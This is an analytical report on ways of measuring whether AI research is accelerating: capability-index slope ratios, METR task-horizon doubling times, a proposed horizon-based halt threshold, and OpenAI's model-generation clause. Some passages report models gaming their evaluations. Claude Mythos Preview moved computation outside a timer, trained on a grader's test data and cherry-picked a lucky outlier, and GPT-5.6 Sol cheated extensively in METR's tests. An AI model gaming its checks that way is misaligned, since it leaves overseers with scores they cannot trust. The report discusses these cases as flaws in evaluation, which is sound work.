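The slope ratio is 3.6 over two months, 1.9 over six months and 1.4 over a year. The jump is the same in all three cases, equal to about five months of progress at the old pace. A slope ratio calculated just after a jump will nearly always look large, and it will fall over time unless more jumps follow.

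To check the slope ratio, Anthropic removed families of benchmarks and groups of models, and reports that the ratio stayed relatively stable, but gives no figures. As a second check, it refitted the index at each past release date using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it is released. The card does not report the result of this second check, even though it bears directly on the false-alarm problem.

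The dataset also had too few hard benchmarks. Most were below Mythos Preview's level, where the logistic curve flattens, so the error bars on the model's score were large. Anthropic concluded that its models' progress had sped up, but that it could not tell whether the faster trend would continue. It attributed the gains it could identify to human research.

### What later models did to the trend

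Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and scored about 1.0 point above the old trend line, within the normal variation. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz took this as a sign that Mythos Preview had been above trend because it was a larger model. If so, a company gains the extra points once, when it first trains a larger class of model, and then improves at the old pace.

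Opus 4.7 is weak evidence of whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research, though, because Anthropic's staff first got access to an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, about seven weeks before Opus 4.7 appeared. Claude Opus 4.8, released on May 28, had more time to benefit from any speedup. Anthropic (2026) found that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier either, and it too was on the old line.

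Claude Mythos 5, in June, was a better test because it did advance the frontier. If the Mythos Preview jump had started a compounding acceleration, the next frontier model should have scored even further above the old trend line. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 reports 161.29 points, against 158.91 for the best version of Mythos Preview. A gain of 2.4 points in nine weeks is about 14 points a year, almost exactly the old slope. Anthropic therefore described the old trend as continuing, shifted up by the size of the jump.

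In July, Anthropic scored Claude Opus 5 at 162.1, nominally its highest result so far, and noted that it was the first Opus model above the old trend. Anthropic called the picture "not conclusive" and did not interpret the result as a further change of slope. The result complicates the explanation that size alone lifted Mythos Preview, because the smaller Opus models should then have stayed on the old trend, unless Anthropic had also made the new Opus larger or trained it on a Mythos model's outputs.

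In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 put that model at 161.98 and concluded that the Mythos Preview jump had been a one-time event. By then the older scores had moved, because Anthropic refits the whole index whenever it adds models and benchmarks:

| Model | June fit | July card | September fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 158.91 | Not stated | Not stated |
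| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.29 | 161.3 | 159.46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Not yet released | 162.1 | 160.73 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not yet released | Not yet released | 161.98 |

Comparing scores from different cards can therefore be badly misleading. Subtracting Mythos 5's June score from Mythos 5.1's September score gives a frontier gain of 0.7 points in twelve weeks, or 3 points a year. Using the September fit for both models gives a gain of 2.5 points, or 11 a year. Comparing the July and September cards would even make Mythos 5.1 look slightly worse than Opus 5.

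The June and September gains add up to 4.9 points over the 21 weeks from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1, or about 12 points a year. At double the old rate, the frontier would have gained 11 points in those 21 weeks. This favours Anthropic's reading, but the 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158.2 to 169.0. If its score were 169.0 and the other scores were unchanged, the frontier would have risen at about double the old rate.

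The rule about frontier models also leaves some room for judgement. In July, Anthropic excluded Opus 5 from the slope calculation as non-frontier because its lead over Mythos 5 was well within the error, but in September the company called Opus 5 its previous frontier. Anyone basing a threshold on a slope ratio would need to specify in advance whether a model with a lead that small counts as frontier.

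### Whether a point is worth the same at every level

Dividing one slope by another makes sense only if a point represents as much progress near the top of the index as near the bottom. On any single benchmark, a point has a fixed meaning because each one multiplies the odds of success (right answers divided by wrong answers) by the same factor. But across benchmarks, the size of a point depends on the models that link each benchmark to the next, so errors in those links can stretch or compress parts of the scale.

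The shape of the curve is also an assumption. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% instead of the logistic curve, and it fitted the data just as well. The two curves agree in the middle of a benchmark's range but differ near the ends, where a frontier model's scores often are when hard benchmarks are scarce.

Some evidence suggests that the index's units are fairly consistent in the middle of the scale. The index rises in a roughly straight line over time, and it tracks the logarithm of training compute and the logarithm of the length of software tasks that models can complete. Ho and colleagues didn't use any of these to fit the index, so such regular patterns would be surprising if the units varied wildly. However, these checks only cover models up to 2025.

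Ho and colleagues suspect that the index overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because nearly all models still score close to zero on them. The first model to do well on such a benchmark could then get too high a capability score, and progress would appear to accelerate until other models had taken the benchmark and a refit had corrected its difficulty estimate. The fall in Mythos 5's score from 161.3 to 159.5 would fit this pattern, although adding new benchmarks can lower a score for other reasons. A company could reduce this risk by waiting for a refit before declaring a threshold crossed, but the warning would come later.

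Some points on the index would matter more than others even if the scale were perfectly uniform. Five points might turn a poor programming assistant into a decent one, and five more might allow a model to run a research project. The index also leaves out speed and price, so a model that did the same work at a tenth of the cost would gain no points, though it could accelerate research a great deal. These limitations are one reason for a developer to keep a separate test of whether models can replace its researchers.

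### How much the choice of benchmarks matters

Ho and colleagues tested their index by refitting it a hundred times, each time leaving out a random set of benchmarks. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, close to the 0.55 from the full set, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. A single slope is therefore fairly stable, but a slope ratio divides one uncertain slope by another, and the later slope usually rests on only a few models.

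Leaving out benchmarks at random also can't reveal a bias that the whole collection shares. Ho and colleagues think their set leans towards mathematics and reasoning. A single score hides this kind of bias, which matters because models have different strengths. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and worse on GeoBench, a test of identifying places from images. Adding coding benchmarks would therefore raise Claude's scores relative to its competitors' without any change in the models.

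The weighting is also partly arbitrary. The index uses each benchmark's overall score, not the answers to individual questions, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its influence.

Anthropic named benchmark selection as the greatest uncertainty in the AECI and acknowledged that another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. It used the benchmarks its staff already tracked, which avoids picking them to suit the result but favours whatever the company was trying to improve. The published error bars come from refitting the index a hundred times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. They show how much a score changes when some of Anthropic's benchmarks are left out, but not how it would change with benchmarks chosen by someone else.

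Freezing the list of benchmarks would prevent anyone from choosing them after seeing a model, but the frozen list would saturate within a few years. A workable compromise is to add new benchmarks under a published rule and refit the baseline period each time. Outsiders can already recalculate the public ECI from public scores and code, but not the AECI, because its most informative benchmarks are private.

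### Training towards the tests

Developers can train models on tasks similar to those in the benchmarks that get public attention, in which case a rise in the index would partly reflect better preparation. Ho and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing nine recent benchmarks for which a major developer had published results with ten for which none had. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the published group, equal to less than three months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced a gap that large, so the difference was not statistically significant.

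With only 19 benchmarks, the comparison could easily have missed a modest effect. It also relied on the assumption that developers had not trained towards unpublished benchmarks, but Anthropic's index depends mostly on internal benchmarks that its own researchers see all the time. A constant amount of preparation for the benchmarks would have little effect on a slope ratio, since it would raise both slopes alike. The ratio would be distorted if preparation increased after the breakpoint, for example because a company began using reinforcement learning on many more test-like tasks.

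METR assessed Mythos 5.1 before release and, in findings that Anthropic published in the September card, reported that the model did markedly better than earlier Claude models on a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun. METR thought it plausible that training had specifically targeted tasks of that kind.

Models can also exploit the scoring. In one of Anthropic's research tasks, Mythos Preview was asked to make a training program run faster and moved the computation to a part of the program that the timer did not cover. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on them. Anthropic could exclude the affected runs only because it had checked the transcripts. Benchmark results collected from outside sources may not have been checked this way.

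### Work that is hard to specify

A benchmark needs a clear task and a way to score the answer, and much of AI research has neither. Researchers have to decide which questions are worth pursuing, notice when a promising result is an error, and work for weeks before they know whether an idea is any good. When Anthropic surveyed 18 of its staff about Mythos Preview, the weaknesses they reported included research taste, checking its own work, and managing ambiguous week-long tasks. Yet the model passed nearly all of Anthropic's automated research tests, some of which the company had rated as equivalent to 40 hours of human work.

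One example from the card shows how both can be true. After optimising a piece of code, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, to get a lucky measurement. It recorded one outlier as a new best result, which would have raised its score on a benchmark that counts the fastest time.

METR found the same split in Mythos 5.1. The model did best on tasks with a clear measure of success and plenty of feedback. It fell short of experts on Sunlight, a test of open-ended research, and on a test of conceptual argument. METR expects real AI research to require more foresight and judgement than the tasks where the model did best, partly because feedback in research is scarcer and more expensive.

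Anthropic has tried to test models on something closer to real work with CoBench, an internal benchmark. The model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved. CoBench ranks models differently from the AECI. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, and that Mythos 5 scored below Mythos Preview in an earlier run. It suggests that Mythos 5.1 ran shorter investigations. Staff still found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful than Opus 5, so the test may have its own flaws.

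This could make a slope ratio too high or too low. If training makes models improve fastest at work that is easy to grade, the index will show an acceleration that researchers hardly notice in their own projects. If models acquired better judgement within a generation or two, research could speed up a good deal while the index kept rising at its old rate, at least until the models built by that research were released.

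## Counting the doubling time of task horizons

METR's time horizon expresses a model's capability in hours of human work, whereas a point on a capability index has no meaning outside that index. The horizon has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, so its doubling time can be used to measure the pace of AI progress.

### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take people a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four files. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes people nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

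METR timed professionals, with about five years' experience on average, as they attempted the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. Where METR had no usable attempts, it relied on estimates by researchers or experts. Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

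probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length, σ is the same S-shaped function as in the capability index, and h and β are numbers that METR fits separately for each model. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β determines how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. With a β of 1, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is 15 minutes.

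A horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on its own, and models usually finish much faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

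### From doubling time to multiplier

If the task horizon doubles every D days, its logarithm rises by (log 2)/D per day, so the acceleration multiplier is the old doubling time divided by the new one. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, about seven months, for models released from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. At twice that speed, the horizon would double about every 104 days and grow 11.5x a year instead of 3.4x.

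Some commentators put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, or 105 days, which gives a multiplier of 2.0. The 3.5-month figure is the midpoint between a fit of about four months for models from 2024 and 2025 and a fit of about three months for 2025 alone. Poleg quotes newer fits of 188 days for the whole record and 129 days since 2023, from METR's results file, which covers 26 models up to April 2026.

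| Fit | Doubling time | Multiplier relative to 207 days |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 1.0 |
| Kwa and colleagues, 2024 models only | 143 days | 1.4 |
| METR's results file, all models to April 2026 | 188 days | 1.1 |
| METR's results file, since 2023 | 129 days | 1.6 |
| Commentators' midpoint | About 105 days | 2.0 |

On the newest fit, the task horizon is growing considerably faster than before, but not twice as fast. The uncertainty in the baseline alone is large, since dividing the ends of the 2025 interval by 129 days gives multipliers of 1.3 and 1.9.

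Taking both figures from the results file would give 188/129, or 1.5. That understates the speedup from older to recent models, because the 188-day fit includes the recent ones. A rough way to avoid the overlap is to split the record at GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 with a horizon of four minutes. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in February 2019, so the horizon doubled 6.9 times in 49 months, or once every 7.1 months. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in April 2026, which is 7.9 more doublings in 37 months, or one every 4.7 months. The multiplier is again about 1.5.

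METR (2026) points out that the long-run slope hardly depends on whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. That holds for one line fitted to the whole record, but a comparison between two periods is more sensitive to GPT-2's horizon. In the rough calculation above, half a second would lower the multiplier to 1.2 and three seconds would raise it to 1.7. A proper fit would vary less because it also uses the models in between.

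### What moves the figures

The start date matters most, as the table shows, and a late start leaves few models to fit. Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models from 2024 and early 2025, and said they had little confidence in the trend fitted to them. They also thought the faster growth might be a one-time boost from companies starting to train models to carry out long sequences of actions.

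METR changed its task suite in early 2026. Most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of them took between one and four hours, the range that leading models were passing through in 2025. A company that happened to train on similar tasks could have moved the trend. The new suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. Both the new suite and the newer models contribute to the shorter doubling times in METR's results file, and the two fits don't separate these effects.

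The measured doubling time can change greatly with the set of tasks. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, they got a doubling time of about 70 days. Part of the reason is that the people who estimated the task lengths underestimated how long the easiest tasks take, which made the weaker models' horizons too short and the later growth too fast. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used another benchmark, with human times estimated by AI, and found a doubling time of about five months. Comparing the 70 days with METR's 207 would give a multiplier of about 3 from the change of benchmark alone.

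Estimated task lengths are a growing problem in METR's own suite. About 12% of the original tasks had estimated lengths, but *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share at 29% for the new suite. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort the acceleration measured in 2025. If the estimates were twice the true lengths, roughly one of the recent doublings would be spurious.

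METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that reasonable alternatives to the standard curve moved the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, by about 1.5x and its 80% horizon by about 2x. METR also found that, with the standard curve, succeeding at more tasks could lower a model's horizon. When it altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, the model had failed a few very easy tasks, and fitting those failures made the curve shallower, which lengthened the 50% horizon.

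Most of the other corrections that METR considered also reduce the newest 50% horizons and barely touch the old ones:

- In March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in its fitting procedure, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.
- Leaving out tasks that are publicly available cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to just over seven hours.
- Allowing for noise in the task lengths might cut frontier horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

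Corrections like these lower the multiplier. Suppose the horizon doubles every 3.5 months for a year, or 3.4 times. If the last model's horizon is really 30% shorter than measured, that removes half a doubling, and the doubling time becomes 4.1 months. Against a baseline of seven months, the multiplier drops from 2.0 to 1.7.

The choice of success rate made little difference to the doubling time in 2025, when Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. Models' 80% horizons were then four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. For Opus 4.6 the gap was about tenfold, so the 80% horizon had fallen roughly one doubling further behind. Some of that may be an artefact of the shallow curve, since most of METR's alternatives raise recent 80% horizons. Still, a threshold based on doubling times would need to specify the success rate as well as the task suite and the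 start date.

### The top of the task suite

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page on May 8, 2026, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The same day, it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so the part of the interval above 30 hours is extrapolated beyond any task a model has attempted.

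Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, calculated in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the growth from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. The best estimate for Mythos Preview was already close to that in the spring, well ahead of the old trend.

The horizon's growth rate by then is much less certain. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours two months earlier, so a rise to 16 hours means doubling every 4.8 months, a multiplier of 1.5 against the old seven months. If the later horizon were actually 55 hours, the doubling time would be 0.9 months and the multiplier nearly 8. If it were 8.5 hours, the horizon would have shrunk. This range is somewhat too wide, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise both models' horizons together. But the intervals can be uninformative even over longer gaps. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark),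 METR* points out that those for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly the better model.

Converting another metric into doublings doesn't solve the problem. *Over eight months of progress in two* converted Mythos Preview's jump on Anthropic's capability index into 2.86 doublings in two months, which would put the model's time horizon at 87 hours, outside METR's interval.

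Analysts can leave out the unreliable measurements. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) drops models with horizons above 16 hours from its trend lines, following what it describes as its source's rule. The resulting doubling time is more trustworthy, but it describes older models, while a threshold is meant to detect a change in the newest ones.

Cheating made the next measurement even less reliable. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its standard setup. According to R&D World, Sol's horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, as it normally does, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. In October, Nguyen and Fithian described the series as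 having ended with Mythos in May. The series therefore covers progress up to spring 2026 and currently cannot show whether progress has sped up with later models.

### Rate and level

A threshold on the doubling time depends on how fast the task horizon grows. A developer could instead set a threshold on the horizon itself, such as 40 hours, regardless of how quickly models reach it.

Models can meet either kind of threshold without meeting the other. The faster trend seems to have started around 2024, when OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, so models that were nowhere near able to do AI research on their own might have met a rate threshold. If the horizon instead kept doubling every seven months, it would go from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours in about two years without any acceleration.

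Rates are also less sensitive to errors that affect all horizons equally. If METR had overestimated every task length by a factor of two, correcting this would halve every horizon and leave the doubling time unchanged. A threshold set at a particular horizon length would then be crossed one doubling time later.

Time horizons differ between kinds of work by far more than a factor of two. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks and found exponential growth in other domains too. But horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, a gap of five to seven doublings. A threshold set at a particular horizon length therefore has to specify the kind of task carefully.

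### A halt at two months

A proposal posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026 would base OpenAI's Critical threshold on the length of a model's time horizon. The author considers the threshold's present wording unmeasurable. Under the proposal, OpenAI would halt once an independent body determined that a model's 50% time horizon had passed two months. The author thinks a good researcher needs roughly that long, without AI, to write a paper that gets into NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The author concedes that the number is somewhat arbitrary and cares more about having a concrete commitment in advance.

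A threshold set at a fixed task horizon avoids most of the choices that make acceleration thresholds hard to judge. Nobody has to agree on a baseline, decide how long a speed-up must last, or work out how much of it AI caused. A model that can do two months of research unaided is also dangerous for much the same reasons whether it arrives quickly or slowly. And an outside body with access to the model could run the test without relying on the company's account of its own progress.

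The author expected the two-month threshold to leave about two years to prepare, at a doubling time of 3.5 months, but it may leave less. METR counts 167 working hours in a month, so two months is 334 hours, which is 4.4 doublings above 16 hours, or about 15 months away. Two years is about right only if two months includes every hour on the calendar, about 1,460 hours, so the threshold needs to define a month.

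Measurement is the biggest difficulty. The line is eleven times longer than the longest task in METR's suite, and someone replying to *You're gonna need a bigger boat* doubts that METR could tell whether a model's horizon exceeds 200 hours. Building a suitable suite would be very expensive. Timing one person on each of 50 tasks of 334 hours would take 16,700 hours, over six times the total for all human attempts in the 2025 paper. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol also suggest that the decision to halt could depend on how the evaluator scores cheating.

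It is also unclear whose working time should define a two-month task. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues in METR's own code as its maintainers did. If the same ratio held for longer work, a task that takes a contractor two months would take an experienced insider between 19 and 67 hours. Most projects that last months also involve other people, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained, so there is no agreed amount of feedback that a model should get while it works.

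Results also depend on the type of work. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents already complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided progress is easy to verify. They do much worse on work that requires strategic judgement. An evaluator who chose easily checked tasks might find that a model had passed the threshold long before it could produce a good research paper.

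A threshold of two months, or 334 hours, may also be too late. Kwa and colleagues thought AI would probably be automating a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. If so, the feedback loop would be well under way before horizons reached 334 hours. A 40-hour threshold would give an earlier warning and need only slightly longer tasks than METR has now. It seems the better choice as a backstop alongside a rate threshold, which is still needed because no horizon level can show whether progress has sped up.

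### Whether every doubling is worth the same

Using the doubling time to measure progress assumes that each doubling represents the same amount of progress. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units, and there is evidence that hours of human work are not equal units.

Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data without assuming that tasks get harder for AI in proportion to the logarithm of their length. They found that difficulty hardly changes between task lengths of about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Leading models' horizons passed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, so they may have grown quickly then even if research did not speed up.

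The same analysis still gives some reason to trust METR's published trend. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, much as a capability index does. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons were. METR's straight-line method seems to have tracked general ability on its tasks, even where the conversion into hours was inaccurate, so its doubling time may be a fair measure of the pace of progress over the range tested so far.

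Beyond that range, many researchers expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially. An AI system that could do everything human experts can, at a given success rate, would have an infinite time horizon at that rate, because no task would be too long for it. If developers ever build such a system, the horizon will have become infinite in a finite time, which is impossible with a constant doubling time. Intuitively, later doublings should also be easier. Going from one-minute to one-hour tasks requires new skills, such as planning and recovering from mistakes, but someone who can manage a six-month project can probably manage a year-long one.

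This would make the doubling time shrink even if research proceeded at a constant pace. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from seven months. After 6.6 doublings, or just under three years, the doubling time has halved, so the multiplier is 2 even though the pace of research hasn't changed. The horizon becomes infinite after 70 months.

The data provide little evidence about whether this is happening. METR compared curves for models up to March 2025 and found that exponential growth fitted much better than hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows four growth curves that fit METR's data equally well and then diverge, though according to a reply, the alternatives would probably fit poorly if extended back to 2019. Small differences between curves have large effects later on. In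 one forecasting model that METR cites, changing how much easier or harder each successive doubling gets moves the predicted arrival of a fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

Longer tasks might also be harder than the current trend suggests. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relation between length and difficulty should stay the same past 30 hours. If difficulty rose more steeply with length, the doubling time would increase even if the pace of research didn't change. A developer that used the doubling time to measure acceleration would have to decide in advance how much it expects the doubling time to change at a steady pace of research, and count only the speed-up beyond that.

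## Counting model generations

OpenAI's test for a fivefold speedup counts finished models. A generational improvement must take one-fifth of the wall-clock time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace must last for several months. OpenAI gives o1 to o3 as an example of a generation and suggests it would take four weeks at the faster pace. Wall-clock time is calendar time, so it includes weeks spent waiting for chips or a safety review.

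OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, but no replacement seems to have appeared by mid-November. OpenAI's *Safety* news page has no new framework among its posts from October 7 to November 9, and the company's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated November 17, keeps the same categories and levels. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. However, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity in September, apparently before the rewrite was finished.

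Only OpenAI's voluntary policy contains the fivefold clause. In May 2026, the company wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. The framework's highest tier for loss of control describes a model that outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and does not mention the pace of progress.

### How long o1 to o3 took

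Both models in OpenAI's example appeared in stages. OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, and the full o1 on December 5. It announced o3 on December 20 but did not release it until April 16, 2025.

| From | To | Days | One-fifth of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview release | o3 announcement | 99 | 20 days, or just under three weeks |
| o1-preview release | o3 release | 216 | 43 days, or about six weeks |
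| o1 release | o3 release | 132 | 26 days, or just under four weeks |
| o1 release | o3 announcement | 15 | 3 days |

OpenAI probably had the 132-day interval in mind, since five times four weeks is 140 days and the framework is dated April 15, 2025, the day before OpenAI released o3. But the clause refers to progress in 2024, and 106 of the 132 days fell in 2025. The 99-day interval fits the wording better. It lies entirely within 2024 and runs from one model's first public appearance to the other's.

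Suppose OpenAI began producing an equally large improvement every 30 days. That would be 4.4 times as fast as in 2024 if o1 to o3 took 132 days, 3.3 times as fast if it took 99, and 7.2 times as fast if it took 216. Only the last would meet the clause. OpenAI could remove this ambiguity by replacing the fraction with "four weeks", though it would still have to say what counts as an equally large improvement.

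Using the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as the example would have moved the threshold much further. GPT-4 came out on March 14, 2023, and GPT-5 came out 877 days later, on August 7, 2025. A fifth of that is 25 weeks, so on this reading OpenAI would cross its threshold with two new generations a year.

### The case for counting models

Measuring the time between model generations requires only two release dates, which anyone can look up. A slope ratio requires hundreds of test scores and a choice of where to split the line, and effective compute requires figures that developers keep secret. A count of releases also never saturates, so the same metric works in 2024 and 2030.

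A new model comes at the end of the research process, so counting models is a useful check on measures that can overstate progress. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), AI agents did less work than people in its research organisation before June 2026. By mid-August they were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday. If an agent's day were worth as much as a researcher's, OpenAI's research labour would have quadrupled. Yet its main models have come out about as often since June as they did in the spring. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind its usage figures, because a failure at any stage of research can hold up the rest.

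OpenAI describes a danger that new capabilities will outrun its oversight. Counting generations also shows this danger much more directly than a doubling time or a slope does, because developers test models and build safeguards one model at a time. OpenAI concluded on August 6 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and released the model four weeks later, on September 3. If an equally large step arrived every four weeks, the next model would be ready just as OpenAI finished securing the last one.

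### OpenAI's releases since o3

The table lists OpenAI's main general-purpose models from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, excluding smaller and specialised ones. The last column divides the 132 days between o1 and o3 by the number of days each step took, assuming that every step is as large as the one from o1 to o3.

| Model | Release date | Days since previous model | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | 132 (since o1) | 1.0 |
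| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 113 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 12, 2025 | 97 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | 29 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | 84 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | 49 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9, 2026 | 77 | 1.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | 56 | 2.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17, 2026 | 75 | 1.8 |

Even on this generous count, OpenAI has not come close to a sustained fivefold speed-up. GPT-5.2 followed GPT-5.1 after 29 days, but the next main model took 84 days. The eight steps after o3 averaged 73 days each, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

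Few people would call GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 a generation, however. The multiplier depends almost entirely on which steps qualify:

| What counts as a generation | Average interval | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| A new whole number (GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra) | 392 days | 0.3 |
| A step that OpenAI presented as large (GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra) | 168 days | 0.8 |
| Every main model since o3 | 73 days | 1.8 |
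| Every named release or update since GPT-6 Astra | 15 days | 8.8 |

The last row is less far-fetched than it looks. After GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and Luna to its system card on September 22 and updated them on October 7. It then released GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26, GPT-6 Cyber on November 5 and GPT-6.2 on November 17. Over two and a half months, no gap was longer than 19 days. Someone who counted each new name as a new generation could argue that OpenAI had met the clause, although most of these were smaller or specialised models.

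Names are a poor guide because companies choose them for marketing and other reasons unrelated to research. OpenAI skipped the name o2 because a phone company already uses it. "Sol" was OpenAI's flagship in the GPT-5.6 family, but by GPT-6.2 it was a cheaper model for everyday work. OpenAI called GPT-5.6 Sol "a step function better" than GPT-5.5, and Mowshowitz agreed in *GPT-5.6*, but the version number rose by only 0.1.

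### How large a step is

To decide whether a new model counts as a generation without relying on its name, a judge has to measure its improvement over the previous model, and the result depends on the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces "a new generation of intelligence", but the model's gains over GPT-5.6 Sol were uneven. The security firm Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, while Sol solved 34. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and Sol 65.7%, though Astra needed only about half as long per task. On a test of predicting whether altered virus shells would package properly, the two models were practically tied, at 0.528 and 0.529.

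GPT-6.2 Astra also raises the question of whether a cheaper model is a better one. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work and 9 points on a science test, each at less than a third of the cost. For a company running thousands of research agents, that saving could matter more than a few points of accuracy. OpenAI's clause doesn't specify how to weigh cost against accuracy.

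The self-improvement ratings don't follow the version numbers either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated Sol below the High level, and OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra below it too. GPT-6.2 Astra reached High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), even though its version number suggests a smaller step.

OpenAI has published little that would help a judge apply the clause. Its five self-improvement tests for GPT-6 Astra cover debugging, writing efficient code for OpenAI's own chips, speeding up the training of a small model, improving an existing model, and machine-learning competitions. In the debugging test, Astra solved 78% of 41 problems that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days, which is still below the company's indicative level for High. These tests measure what a model can do in a research setting, but none measures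 how long a generation takes. In its contents, the GPT-6.2 card lists evaluations for Critical biological and cyber capabilities, but for self-improvement it lists only evaluations for High.

That may be changing. Mowshowitz's (2026) review of the GPT-6.2 card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, has a section on an "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index". If OpenAI now keeps its own index, it could define a generation as the number of points between o1 and o3. The clause would then be much easier to apply, but it would have the same problems as capability indices and lose the simplicity that made generations attractive.

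### Models that nobody outside has seen

A release date marks when a company chose to sell a model, which may be later than when it finished the model. OpenAI was running training experiments on Astra-class models between July 20 and August 6, within a month of releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) shows that it had evaluation results for Astra by August 7. GPT-5.6 Sol could also be dated either to its wider release or to when OpenAI first gave it to a small group of partners at the US government's request. METR had tested it in June. Dating Sol two weeks earlier would lengthen the gap before GPT-6 Astra from 56 days to 70.

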